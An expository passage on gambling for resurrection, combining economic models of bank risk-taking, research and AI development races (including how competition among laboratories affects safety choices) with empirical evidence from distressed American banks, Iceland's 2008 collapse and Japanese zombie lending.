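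Supervisors also constrain banks. Buser, Chen and Kane (1981) argued that a bank gets deposit insurance in exchange for both paying premiums and accepting the FDIC's restrictions on its activities. The FDIC can take over a bank before its charter has lost all its value. The US FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 built on this with prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to step in early as a bank's capital runs down.

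Early intervention works by taking the decision away from the owners, but the threat of it can encourage them to gamble. Suppose a supervisor will close any bank whose assets are below 104 at the next inspection, pay its depositors and return what is left to the owners. The owners of a bank with assets of 103 and future profits of 10 will get back 3 if they play safe. If they gamble, they have a one-in-four chance of getting 30.1 plus the future profits, and that chance is worth about 10. Without the rule, they would play safe and keep 3 + 10 = 13. A higher closure threshold therefore shifts the temptation to gamble to better-capitalised banks, unless the supervisor restricts those banks before the inspection.

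Early intervention and future profits can still complement each other. In the original example, future profits of 10 are enough to keep every solvent bank from gambling, so a supervisor would need to take control only when a bank becomes insolvent. Where future profits are small, the supervisor must act sooner.

Those who expect gambling reply that these restraints come from outside and can be missing. Neither creditors nor supervisors restrained the insolvent thrifts in the savings and loan crisis. According to Ben-David and colleagues, the belief that gambling for resurrection had contributed to that crisis explicitly motivated the law Congress passed in 1991.

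The reply is persuasive about creditors and supervisors, whose control can make a bank safer without changing what its owners want. Caution at a closely supervised bank is therefore poor evidence about what an unsupervised actor would do. The reply applies less well to future profits and managers' careers, which affect what the decision-makers want. But outsiders influence even these, because they decide when a firm has failed and whether its managers must leave.

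### Falling back on habit

All the explanations so far assume that people in trouble work out what would benefit them. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that a threat changes how people make decisions. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied an organisation that was cutting staff, describe a threat in this theory as an outside event or circumstance in which people expect harm to their vital interests.

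According to Staw and colleagues, a threatened organisation takes in less information, through fewer channels, and passes control to fewer people higher up. Both changes push it towards the response it has practised most. They called this threat rigidity and thought it could also occur in individuals and groups.

Such an organisation is unlikely to seek out an unfamiliar long shot, but its usual response can itself be a gamble. If a lender has always made speculative property loans, falling back on habit means making more of them. Staw and colleagues did not regard rigidity as harmful in general. A response that worked before may be the right one when circumstances change gradually, but it may make the threat worse after a radical change.

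Their theory also predicts that groups behave differently when they expect to lose. A group that blames an outside threat and believes it can prevail unites behind its leaders and ignores unusual proposals. If it blames its own failings or does not expect to win, cohesion falls, members dissent and control loosens. The theory therefore gives only weak grounds for expecting caution from a group that thinks it is losing, the case most relevant to gambling for resurrection.

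Staw and colleagues built the argument from earlier research. Much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and they warned that these studies did not all define threat or control the same way. More than four decades later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) concluded that researchers had often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions, and called for work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

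Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, suggests the opposite of threat-rigidity theory, because it allows for people who gamble to escape a loss. George et al. (2006) combined the two theories to predict how organisations respond to threats to their legitimacy, so they can be compatible. But together they give no general reason to expect a losing actor to be cautious.

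### Giving up in research races

A competitor that is far behind may stop spending. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled a race in which technical progress is uncertain and each competitor responds to the other's position. The leader makes more effort than the follower in their model, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found similar results for a two-stage patent race. When falling behind reduces a competitor's effort, economists call this the discouragement effect.

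Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, uses a race made up of separate battles to explain why a player who is behind may give up. Suppose the prize is 100, the leader needs one more win and the laggard needs two. In each battle, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the laggard wins the current battle, the next one decides the race. Each player will then spend 25 for an even chance at the prize, so reaching the deciding battle is worth 50 − 25 = 25.

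The laggard fights the current battle for that 25, because losing gives it nothing. The leader fights for 75, the difference between winning the prize now and going to the decider. In equilibrium the leader spends about 14.1 and the laggard about 4.7, and the laggard wins the battle a quarter of the time. Both spend less than they would if level.

The effect is even stronger if the player who makes more effort always wins the battle. Tied players then put so much effort into the deciding battle that neither expects to gain from reaching it, so the player who is behind makes no effort in the current one.

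Catching up is worth little in these races because the laggard would then face another costly contest. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a follower may even quit when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. In their first model, experience raises a firm's chance of success, and both firms would lose money if they stayed in until one made the discovery. The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point at which it can break even. The follower knows that it will have to leave then, so it drops out at the start.

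A follower may stay in the race if it has some chance of overtaking the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues get this result by adding a preliminary discovery that the follower might make first, and also by letting the follower gain ground before the leader can see what it is doing. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, find that laggards keep trying over a long contest when no lead is secure. In a best-of-many series, an early win counts until the series ends, so a leader can build an advantage that discourages its rival. If a player must instead win several battles in a row, one defeat wipes out the leader's progress, and over a long contest the players together spend almost the full value of the prize. The discouragement effect should therefore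 be weaker in a field where a new technique can make an old lead worthless.

In other models, the laggard tries harder than the leader. *Keep on Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) examines a series of battles in which each win gives an advantage in later ones. In this model, the laggard's expected effort exceeds the leader's at some stage, most often when the laggard is far behind or the series is nearly over. Deng and colleagues also cite Gelder (2014), in whose model a severe penalty for losing can make a laggard fight much harder than the leader.

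A penalty like Gelder's could also encourage gambling. In the earlier tournament, doubling the spread carried a 5% chance of losing 1,000, and a laggard with full liability refused to do so for a prize of 100. If there were also a penalty of more than about 233 for coming second, the laggard would accept the risk, because winning would both earn the prize and avoid the penalty. As with the bank's future profits, the penalty discourages risk only if the competitor can avoid it by being cautious.

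Most of these models let competitors choose how much effort to make, but not how much risk to take. In Liu's model, the follower can gamble or quit. If the gamble's results barely vary, the follower quits almost as soon as it falls behind, because only the chance of a lucky jump would keep it in the contest.

When the risky move is worse on average than the safe one, Liu's follower also falls further behind before quitting if the prize is larger or the running cost is lower. As the running cost approaches zero, the gap at which it quits grows without limit. A laggard whose running costs somebody else pays may therefore keep gambling long after a competitor spending its own money would have quit.

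## The case that rivalry matters more than rank

A leader can have as much reason to cut safety as the competitor behind it. Cutting safety means skipping or weakening precautions to develop or deploy sooner or with more capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this pressure without mentioning who is ahead. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, and a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures if it thinks other countries have not. Several economic models predict that competitors will cut safety even when nobody is losing.

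### Speed against spread

In the two-player tournament, the laggard's chance of winning depends on the gap divided by the spread, so extra spread helps the laggard and hurts the leader. Extra speed helps whichever player has it. With a spread of 1, a small gain in speed adds to a player's chance of winning at these rates:

| Gap | Laggard's chance | Leader's chance | Chance added per unit of speed, for either player |
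|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.05 |

The rate at which extra speed raises a player's chance of winning is the height of the bell curve at a distance from its centre equal to the gap. The curve is symmetric, so both players gain equally from the same increase in speed. A tenth of a unit adds about 4 percentage points to a player's chance of winning when the two are level and 2.4 points when the gap is 1. The temptation to cut safety for speed is therefore greatest in a close race. If both players cut safety equally, the gap stays the same and neither gains an advantage from the extra risk.

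The equality holds only for small gains. A larger gain, such as the half unit considered earlier, helps the laggard more, because it brings the laggard closer to level but puts the leader further ahead.

With more than two competitors, the leader can even gain the most from a small increase in speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a contest in which each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A laboratory one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. By Gan's formula, another month would add about 1.9 percentage points to the leader's chance but only 1.3 to either rival's. The rivals gain less because each must beat the other as well as the leader.

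Rank matters again if cutting safety widens the spread of outcomes, or if the two players stand to lose different amounts. Suppose gaining an extra tenth of a unit of speed carries some chance of a shared disaster, an accident that harms all competitors whoever causes it. If the disaster only destroys the prize of 100, a leader with a gap of 1 risks expected winnings of 84, while the laggard risks only 16. The leader would accept up to a 2.7% chance of disaster for the extra speed, and the laggard up to 13.8%.

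If each player also loses 1,000 in the disaster, those limits fall to 0.21% and 0.25%. Both have so much to lose that the laggard's poor prospects make little difference. So the laggard is much more reckless than the leader only if losing the contest is nearly as bad for it as the disaster.

### Loosening restrictions together

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies developers who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if anybody's restrictions are looser than some unknown critical level, a catastrophe strikes everyone. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each player, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which may differ between players. A player's expected payoff is

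(1 − F) × (chance of winning) × π − F,

where F is the probability of catastrophe. F depends only on the loosest restrictions that anybody has chosen.

A developer with tighter restrictions than its rival can therefore loosen them to the rival's level without adding any risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. So all developers choose the same restrictions in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each makes a definite choice and none would gain by changing it alone. The developer who values winning most determines how loose those restrictions are. It is always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all restrictions, because once one has done so, caution by the others cannot reduce the danger.

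Polborn shows that the risk can be high even if every player fears catastrophe far more than it wants to win. Suppose the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from catastrophe (π = 0.1), and risk rises in proportion to looseness. Each player's chance of winning is its looseness raised to a power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players, so a larger α makes a technical advantage more decisive. With two players, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% when α = 3 and 41.7% when α = 30. A single player would be certain to win, so it would take no risk.

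Polborn's players differ in how much they value winning, but none of them starts behind. We can add a laggard to the example with α = 3 by supposing that one player would win only 20% of the time if both chose the same restrictions. On its own, the leader would have no reason to go beyond a 4.3% risk of catastrophe, but the laggard has reason to push the risk to 4.5%, and the leader then matches it. The laggard is slightly more reckless than the leader, but the risk is still lower than the 6.7% that evenly matched rivals would run, because a small advantage is less likely to decide an uneven contest.

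Fear of disaster does even less to restrain competitors who think it will be equally likely whoever deploys first. Suppose the first to deploy wins 100 unless there is a disaster, which has a probability of 20% and costs everyone 1,000. The two positions are worth

first = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120,

second = −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Coming first is better by 80 however bad the disaster is, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the cancellation effect. Yet both competitors would be better off if nobody deployed. In the paper's model, firms may deploy as quickly as possible even when they expect a loss, and this happens under a wider range of conditions when the catastrophic risk is higher.

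Neither competitor in this example has limited liability, so each would bear its full loss of 1,000. They ignore the loss because they do not think their own choice affects it. If one of them could cut the probability of disaster to 10% by letting its rival go first, its expected loss from coming second would be only 100, and it would wait. Private liability, a penalty that only the firm responsible pays, also depends on the firm's own choice, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that it makes unsafe deployment less attractive.

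### The number of rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

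Once the number of firms passes a critical level, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race to build it. Dziuda explained in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. But if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

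Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result. Adding a third equal player to the example with α = 3 lowers the risk from 6.7% to 6.1%, because each player is less likely to win by loosening its restrictions slightly, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for it as before.

The disagreement depends partly on whose carelessness can cause the disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that only the winning team's safety matters. Each of five equal teams wins a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness can harm it only that often. When teams do not know their own or each other's capabilities, extra rivals reduce the expected harm to a team from cutting its own safety but leave the expected benefit unchanged, so each team becomes less careful as the field grows. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a reckless developer endangers itself whether it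 wins or loses.

Gan finds a third pattern in a model where every laboratory contributes to the danger. If the total hazard at a given pace of research stays the same as laboratories join, each one takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it adds, so all of them race harder. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. If each new laboratory adds its own full hazard instead, the incentive to race can weaken beyond three laboratories, but the total risk still rises in Gan's cases because there are more sources of danger.

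Gan also estimates how much of the risk comes from the contest. With three laboratories, a common limit on research would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Removing only the reward for arriving early would reduce it to 12%. Keeping the reward, but making each laboratory take full account of the hazard from its own research, would reduce it to 33%. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the difference between 75% and 6% if the reward is removed first, but 39% if the laboratories are first made to account for the hazard.

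These figures are not evidence of how hard real laboratories race, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce the assumed amount of research. But the laboratories in the example are identical, so a dangerous race can arise in the model without a laggard.

### What the less capable team does

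Armstrong and colleagues include teams of unequal ability in their model. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success is relative to a shared disaster. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

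If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

leader's safety = gap / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the gap is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of s. The laggard can let the leader win, which is worth 0.5s to it. To overtake, it must reduce its own safety to just below s − 0.2, so winning would be worth about s − 0.2. That is better than losing when s is above 0.4, so 0.4 is the safest the leader can be without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. The leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster. If the gap were 0.4, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

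Under the scoring rule, the less capable team must choose a safety level of 0.2 in the first case to keep the leader at 0.4, so it is the more reckless of the two. But it loses, so its own low safety never causes the disaster. The danger comes from the leader lowering its safety to stay ahead of a close rival, and the danger shrinks as the less capable team falls further behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capabilities. A weak team then takes more risk than a strong one because it seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own lack of safety, and it values the extra chance of winning. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4. The weak team resembles the laggard that gambles in a tournament. But the more capable team always wins, so disaster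 is most likely when all the teams are weak.

If no team knows even its own capability, nobody can tell who is behind, and all teams choose the same safety level. Comparing the three cases shows how much danger exists before anyone knows where they stand. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
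|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

With an enmity of 1, three quarters of the risk is present before either team knows whether it is ahead. There is no risk at an enmity of 0.5 until the teams learn something about their capabilities, so rank can matter a great deal even though the laggard never builds the dangerous system.

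### Does catching up add danger?

A laggard that races to catch up may only be reaching a level of capability whose dangers the leader has already created. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this with two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the size of the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

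A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth the same to the firms as it is under the actual, changing rate. What the firms do depends on how it compares with two cutoffs:

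lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β),

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α.

The factor 1 − g is how much faster racing is than keeping pace with safety. If both firms slow to safety's pace, each firm's capability grows more slowly, but so does its rival's, so each loses an amount equal to the lower cutoff. A firm that slows alone loses the full α for each unit of speed it gives up, because its rival keeps advancing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

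If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium. In this range, firms that start level at the safety threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing in a Markov equilibrium, one in which they respond only to their current positions. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if the other will keep racing regardless. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

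In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader may pause or slow down until its rival catches up. If the firms are level at the safety threshold, they then advance together at the same pace as safety. The follower isn't gambling when it races, because until it draws level, its progress raises its own profit without adding to the risk of disaster. That risk depends only on the more advanced firm.

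The follower's pursuit still affects what the leader does. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is at the safety threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader races, its future profits are worth 0.345 per unit of its current profit. Slowing to the speed of safety until the follower catches up gives 0.340 if both firms then race and, by the same formulas, 0.370 if both then keep to the speed of safety. The leader will therefore slow down if it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level.

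The size of the gap also matters, because the longer the leader waits, the more profit it loses to the follower's progress. With the same figures, slowing down at once is better for the leader than racing forever only if the gap is less than about 0.29. Fudenberg and Koh add that the follower has a reason to hurry, because slowing down would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

A close follower therefore makes the leader more cautious here, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it makes the leader more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish wins for good, so the leader takes more risks to avoid being overtaken. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning profits after the laggard catches up, so a leader that has lost its lead can still benefit from a safe, shared pace.

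Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader far above the safety threshold may race forever, because stopping would not make its existing technology safe and waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can race for a while before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may then survive only if that delay is short.

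A laggard that catches up adds no risk if only the most advanced capability is dangerous. But suppose each developer's systems can cause a disaster independently, with a monthly risk of 4% from the leader's systems and 2% from the laggard's. The combined monthly risk is 5.9%, and it rises to 7.8% if the laggard's systems become as risky as the leader's. If only the leader's systems mattered, the risk would stay at 4%. Gan assumes that a catastrophe can start at any laboratory, so a laboratory that is behind also adds risk.

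Under this change, a laggard with equally good precautions is still no more dangerous than the leader was at the same capability. It would be more dangerous only if it were less safe at that capability, as when a laggard deploys a technology it does not understand. Fudenberg and Koh's model excludes this because both firms share one safety threshold, so a laggard that reaches the leader's level is as safe as the leader was. If each firm had its own threshold, a laggard whose safety work fell behind its capabilities could cause a disaster while still in second place.

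## Do failing banks gamble?

Banks are useful for testing the theory because they file detailed financial reports and many have come close to failure while their deposits were insured. The results conflict. Accounts of American thrifts, Icelandic banks and Japanese banks describe lenders that expanded or carried on when they should have cut back. But Ben-David and colleagues examined thousands of American commercial banks and found that the typical bank in distress shrank and reduced its measured risk.

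### The thrifts' demand for deposits

A bank needs more money to gamble on a larger scale. Benston and Kaufman (1997), whom Ben-David and colleagues quote, argued that zombie thrifts in the 1980s paid savers more than the market rate and charged borrowers less, which made it hard for solvent thrifts to make a profit.

Borrowing and lending on these terms would explain why the thrifts' losses kept growing after the interest-rate shock that first made them insolvent. But incompetence, bad luck and fraud also cost an insurer money, so the size of the final bill doesn't show what caused it. Akerlof and Romer thought that looting explained more than gambling did. High deposit rates aren't clear evidence of gambling either, because a weak bank may have to pay more just to keep its existing depositors. This seems to have happened to some distressed banks that received government capital in the 2008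 crisis. Ben-David and colleagues found that these banks offered higher rates than other distressed banks while their deposits shrank faster.

### Iceland's last year

The evidence from Iceland is more direct, because investigators could see who received the loans. After the country's three main banks collapsed in October 2008, its parliament set up a commission that could demand information from any bank, regulator or politician. In *Gambling for resurrection in Iceland*, Baldursson and Portes (2013) used the commission's records to reconstruct what the banks had done.

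Iceland's banking system grew from one times the country's annual output in 1998 to nine times in 2008, according to Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson (2017), in *The Rise, the Fall, and the Resurrection of Iceland*. When international credit markets seized up in August 2007, the three banks (Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki) lost much of their access to long-term funding. Their combined assets still grew until the end of 2007, when they reached €124 billion, although a cautious bank would have started to shrink and build up foreign currency. Lending fell early in 2008, but the parent banks of Kaupthing and Landsbanki soon began to expand it again.

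Much of the lending went to the banks' own shareholders, or to people buying the banks' shares.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Glitnir's loans to its controlling shareholder, Baugur Group, and related firms | About 40% of Glitnir's capital, September 2007 | 85%, March 2008 |
| The three banks' financing of purchases of their own shares | 12% of their capital, end of 2006 | 26%, mid-2008 |
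| Loans secured on shares that were fully covered by the collateral | 90%, end of 2007 | 70%, 2008 |

When a bank lends a customer money to buy the bank's own shares and accepts only those shares as security, it is betting on its own survival, because it takes back the risk that its shareholders are supposed to bear. If the share price collapses, the loan goes bad just when the bank most needs its capital.

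In 2008, Kaupthing also lent about €1 billion more to companies related to a board member of its main shareholder, while other lenders were protecting themselves against him. Baldursson and Portes note that the interest rate on these loans was much lower than Kaupthing would have had to pay to borrow in the market.

Baldursson and Portes concluded that the banks might well have survived if their managers had acted promptly in the summer of 2007, but that the owners might not have, because they had borrowed so heavily themselves. A smaller, safer bank was therefore of little use to owners who needed markets to recover. Baldursson and Portes also considered whether the owners took risks because the banks were only a small part of their wealth. They thought this might help explain the risk-taking from 2003 to 2007. It fitted the final year less well, and the owners seemed to have a substantial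 part of their wealth in the banks.

### Zombie lending

Zombie lending, which economists also call evergreening, means giving new or renewed credit to an otherwise insolvent borrower, often so that it can keep paying its old loans. The bank avoids reporting a loss because the old loan still appears sound.

Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and records its assets at 105, of which 85 are sound and 20 is a loan to a struggling firm. If the bank called in the loan today, it would recover only 12, so its assets are worth 97 and the deposit insurer would have to pay the missing 3. If the bank renews the loan, it can keep reporting 105 and stay open.

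Renewing the loan may be a gamble. Suppose the firm has a one-in-four chance of repaying the full 20 next year, and the bank will otherwise recover 8. Renewal lowers the average recovery from 12 to 11 but gives the owners a stake worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. It also raises the insurer's expected loss from 3 to 0.75 × 7 = 5.25.

Suppose instead that the firm cannot recover, and the bank is certain to get 11 next year. The owners have no chance of a surplus, but the managers keep their jobs for another year and the owners may collect another dividend. This bank is delaying a loss, and would do so even if the loan offered no spread.

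The best-known evidence comes from Japan, where a collapse in property and share prices in the early 1990s left many banks with bad loans. In *Unnatural Selection*, Peek and Rosengren (2005) found that firms in poor financial condition were more likely to receive additional credit. The pattern was stronger at banks whose reported capital was close to the regulatory minimum.

That detail suggests the motive was to delay losses. A bank whose reported capital is close to the minimum has a reason not to write down a loan, whatever it thinks of the borrower's chances. A bank that only wanted to postpone losses would favour borrowers likely to survive another year, whereas a gambler would favour those with a small chance of a very large recovery. The motives overlap, because delay also gives the bank time in which the economy might improve enough to save its borrowers.

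Zombie lending can do damage whatever the lender's motive. In *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) found that healthy firms invested less and hired more slowly as zombie firms became more common in their industries. The zombie firms kept customers and workers they would otherwise have lost.

American banks delay recognising losses too. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used confidential records of bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that just after an examination, banks became much more likely to revise accounts they had already filed, especially if they were troubled. These revisions can explain up to half of the decline in a failing bank's capital ratio over its last five years. The paper also cites research from Portugal in which on-site inspections made banks less likely to refinance zombie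 firms.

### What distressed American banks did

Ben-David and colleagues used quarterly accounts from 15,915 American commercial banks for 1985–1994 and 8,131 for 2005–2014, periods that each included a crisis. They compared how distressed banks and other banks changed over the following year, allowing for differences in size, location and other characteristics.

In the study, a bank counted as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on both its capital ratio and its Z-score. The capital ratio is equity as a share of assets, and the Z-score is the number of standard deviations a bank's returns would have to fall to wipe out its equity. About 4% of observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both conditions. These banks were more than 20 percentage points more likely than other banks to fail within three years, while the average rate was about 2%.

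Many of the distressed banks were weak enough for the bank example to apply. Their equity averaged 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second, equivalent to assets of about 104.5 and 106 for a bank that owes 100. In the example, such a bank gambles if its assets are below 109.6 and it expects no future profits, but if it expects future profits of 5, it gambles only below about 104. Even modest future profits could therefore keep the average distressed bank from taking that gamble.

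On average, distressed banks became smaller and better capitalised than they would have been if they had followed the pattern of other banks:

| Change over the next year, relative to other banks | 1985–1994 | 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio | +0.8 percentage points | +0.8 percentage points, but about +0.3 in the crisis |
| Dividends | −25.5% | −30.5% |
| Total assets | −8.3% | −10.2% in the crisis |
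| Loans | −8.9% | −9.5% in the crisis |

Distressed banks raised their capital ratios even though they were losing about 7% of their equity each quarter. They offset the losses by issuing shares, taking money from parent companies and cutting dividends. In the first period, they also lowered their deposit rates slightly relative to other banks, and their deposits fell by 9.3%. Benston and Kaufman had described thrifts doing the opposite.

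Distressed banks' earnings also became less volatile in both periods. In the second, when regulators weighted each type of asset by its riskiness, these banks reduced their risk-weighted assets. Lending to executives also fell; a rise might have been a sign that insiders were enriching themselves.

Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because a bank selected for unusually volatile earnings will often have steadier earnings later even if it does nothing. Ben-David and colleagues adjusted for this problem in their balance-sheet results by accounting for earlier changes and, in the second period, by comparing each bank with its own average over the previous five years. The fall in assets and deposits is therefore stronger evidence of caution than the fall in volatility.

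They also checked whether the banks that failed had behaved differently, since a study that follows banks for a year leaves out those that fail sooner. The failed banks had also cut their assets, liabilities and staff. Their capital ratios fell sharply because they made large losses and most raised no new equity. A falling capital ratio before failure is therefore poor evidence of gambling.

Research on other institutions has found similar caution. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study by Bidder, Krainer and Shapiro in which banks that lost money in the 2014 oil slump took steps to reduce their debts. They also cite work on Italian banks whose profits had dropped sharply. About a third of them recovered, and those that did had cut credit to their riskiest borrowers.

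*When Gambling for Resurrection is Too Risky* (Kirti, 2024) found that the insurance companies hit hardest by the 2008 crisis reduced their risk. Insurers depend less than banks on money that customers can withdraw at once, so the threat of a run is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen, by contrast, found that listed American banks tended to make their assets riskier after their share prices slumped. Ben-David and colleagues object that this study did not directly compare distressed banks with others.

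However, their own results also weaken when they use share prices. When they measured listed banks' distress by the market value of equity instead of its value in the accounts, they found no significant change in capital ratios. This matters because Kane defined insolvency by market values. But falling share prices made a large fraction of listed banks look distressed during the crisis, so the test doesn't clearly support either side.

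### A reckless minority

Ben-David and colleagues found an average fall of 8.3% in distressed banks' assets for 1985–1994, but some of those banks could still have gambled. The average would be the same if one bank in ten had expanded its assets by 30% while the other nine shrank by about 12.6%. The researchers think it likely that some distressed banks took more risk.

A few such banks could account for much of an insurer's losses, especially if they were large. In both periods, larger distressed banks generally did less to raise their capital ratios, although banks with more than $50 billion in assets were an exception in the second period.

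The banks that later failed shrank on average, and on most measures they shrank more than the survivors, even though we would expect gamblers to be more common among them because most bad gambles lose. In 1985–1994, however, distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived, which is the main hint of gambling.

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, found that failing banks relied increasingly on expensive funding from outside their core depositors. This is a similar hint of gambling, from a longer record. A gambling bank would need such funding to expand, but a bank whose ordinary depositors were leaving would need it too.

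### Risks missing from the accounts

Banks' accounts may also fail to reveal gambling. Ben-David and colleagues measured, among other things, the share of loans on which borrowers were keeping up their payments. This share rose at distressed banks in the first period, which suggests safer lending, but zombie lending can raise it too. In the earlier example, the bank that renewed the bad loan would report no problem with it.

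Iceland's banks would have been hard to detect in this way. Each bank's reported capital stayed above the 8% regulatory minimum until the end, even after the parliamentary commission subtracted the money the bank had lent against its own shares. All three banks easily passed the stress tests that Iceland's supervisor published in August 2008, less than two months before the collapse. Baldursson and Portes had themselves relied on public accounts in a 2007 report that called the banks' expansion abroad "a remarkable success story". Iceland's Chamber of Commerce paid Portes for that report.

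A bank can shrink while taking more risk with the assets it keeps. The Icelandic banks' total lending fell in the first quarter of 2008, but Glitnir's loans to Baugur, its main shareholder, peaked as a share of the bank's capital in March. Researchers looking only at total assets would have concluded that the banks were being cautious in those months.

Ben-David and colleagues reply that distressed banks would have had to hide the extra risk from their business partners as well, or those partners might have stopped dealing with them. That doubt is reasonable for thousands of ordinary banks. In Iceland, some outsiders became suspicious. A group from Bear Stearns and four hedge funds visited Reykjavik in January 2008 to confirm their decision to bet against Icelandic assets. But other lenders supplied enough money, much of it short-term, to keep the Icelandic banks open for nine more months.

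### How much supervision explains

Supervisors may have forced distressed American banks to be careful. Ben-David and colleagues tested this by leaving out the banks subject to prompt corrective action under the 1991 law, and their results barely changed. Distressed banks also reduced their debts before the law existed, so the law cannot be the main reason for their caution.

This does not rule out other kinds of supervision. Correia and colleagues found that more than 80% of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had first faced a public enforcement action by a federal agency, compared with 35% of those that did not fail. Only about a quarter of the failed banks had been subject to prompt corrective action. A sample that excluded them would still include many banks under orders from a supervisor, as well as any that had changed their behavior after a private warning.

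Differences in supervision could also help explain why the American results differ from the other cases. Officials let insolvent thrifts stay open in the 1980s, and Iceland's supervisor let the banks write their own rules for deciding which borrowers counted as related. Failing banks might gamble when supervision is lax but act cautiously when they are closely watched. But the thrifts and the Icelandic banks differed from ordinary American commercial banks in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish that supervision made the difference.

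### Fraud that looks like gambling

Some of the behaviour that observers call gambling may have been fraud. If Glitnir's owners never expected to repay their loans, they gained whether or not the bank survived, which would make this looting. If they meant to hold on to their companies until markets recovered, they were gambling with the bank's money. The loan figures alone are compatible with either account.

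Kaupthing's trading in its own shares raises the same difficulty. From June to September 2008, the bank made more than 60% of all purchases of its shares on the Icelandic exchange. It then sold large blocks privately, often to buyers whose purchases it financed. In September, a Qatari investor bought 5.1% of Kaupthing, which raised confidence in the bank. Investors did not know that Kaupthing had financed the purchase or that the buyer bore no risk. Prosecutors indicted Kaupthing's top managers over this deal in 2012 and six Landsbanki executives for market manipulation in 2013.

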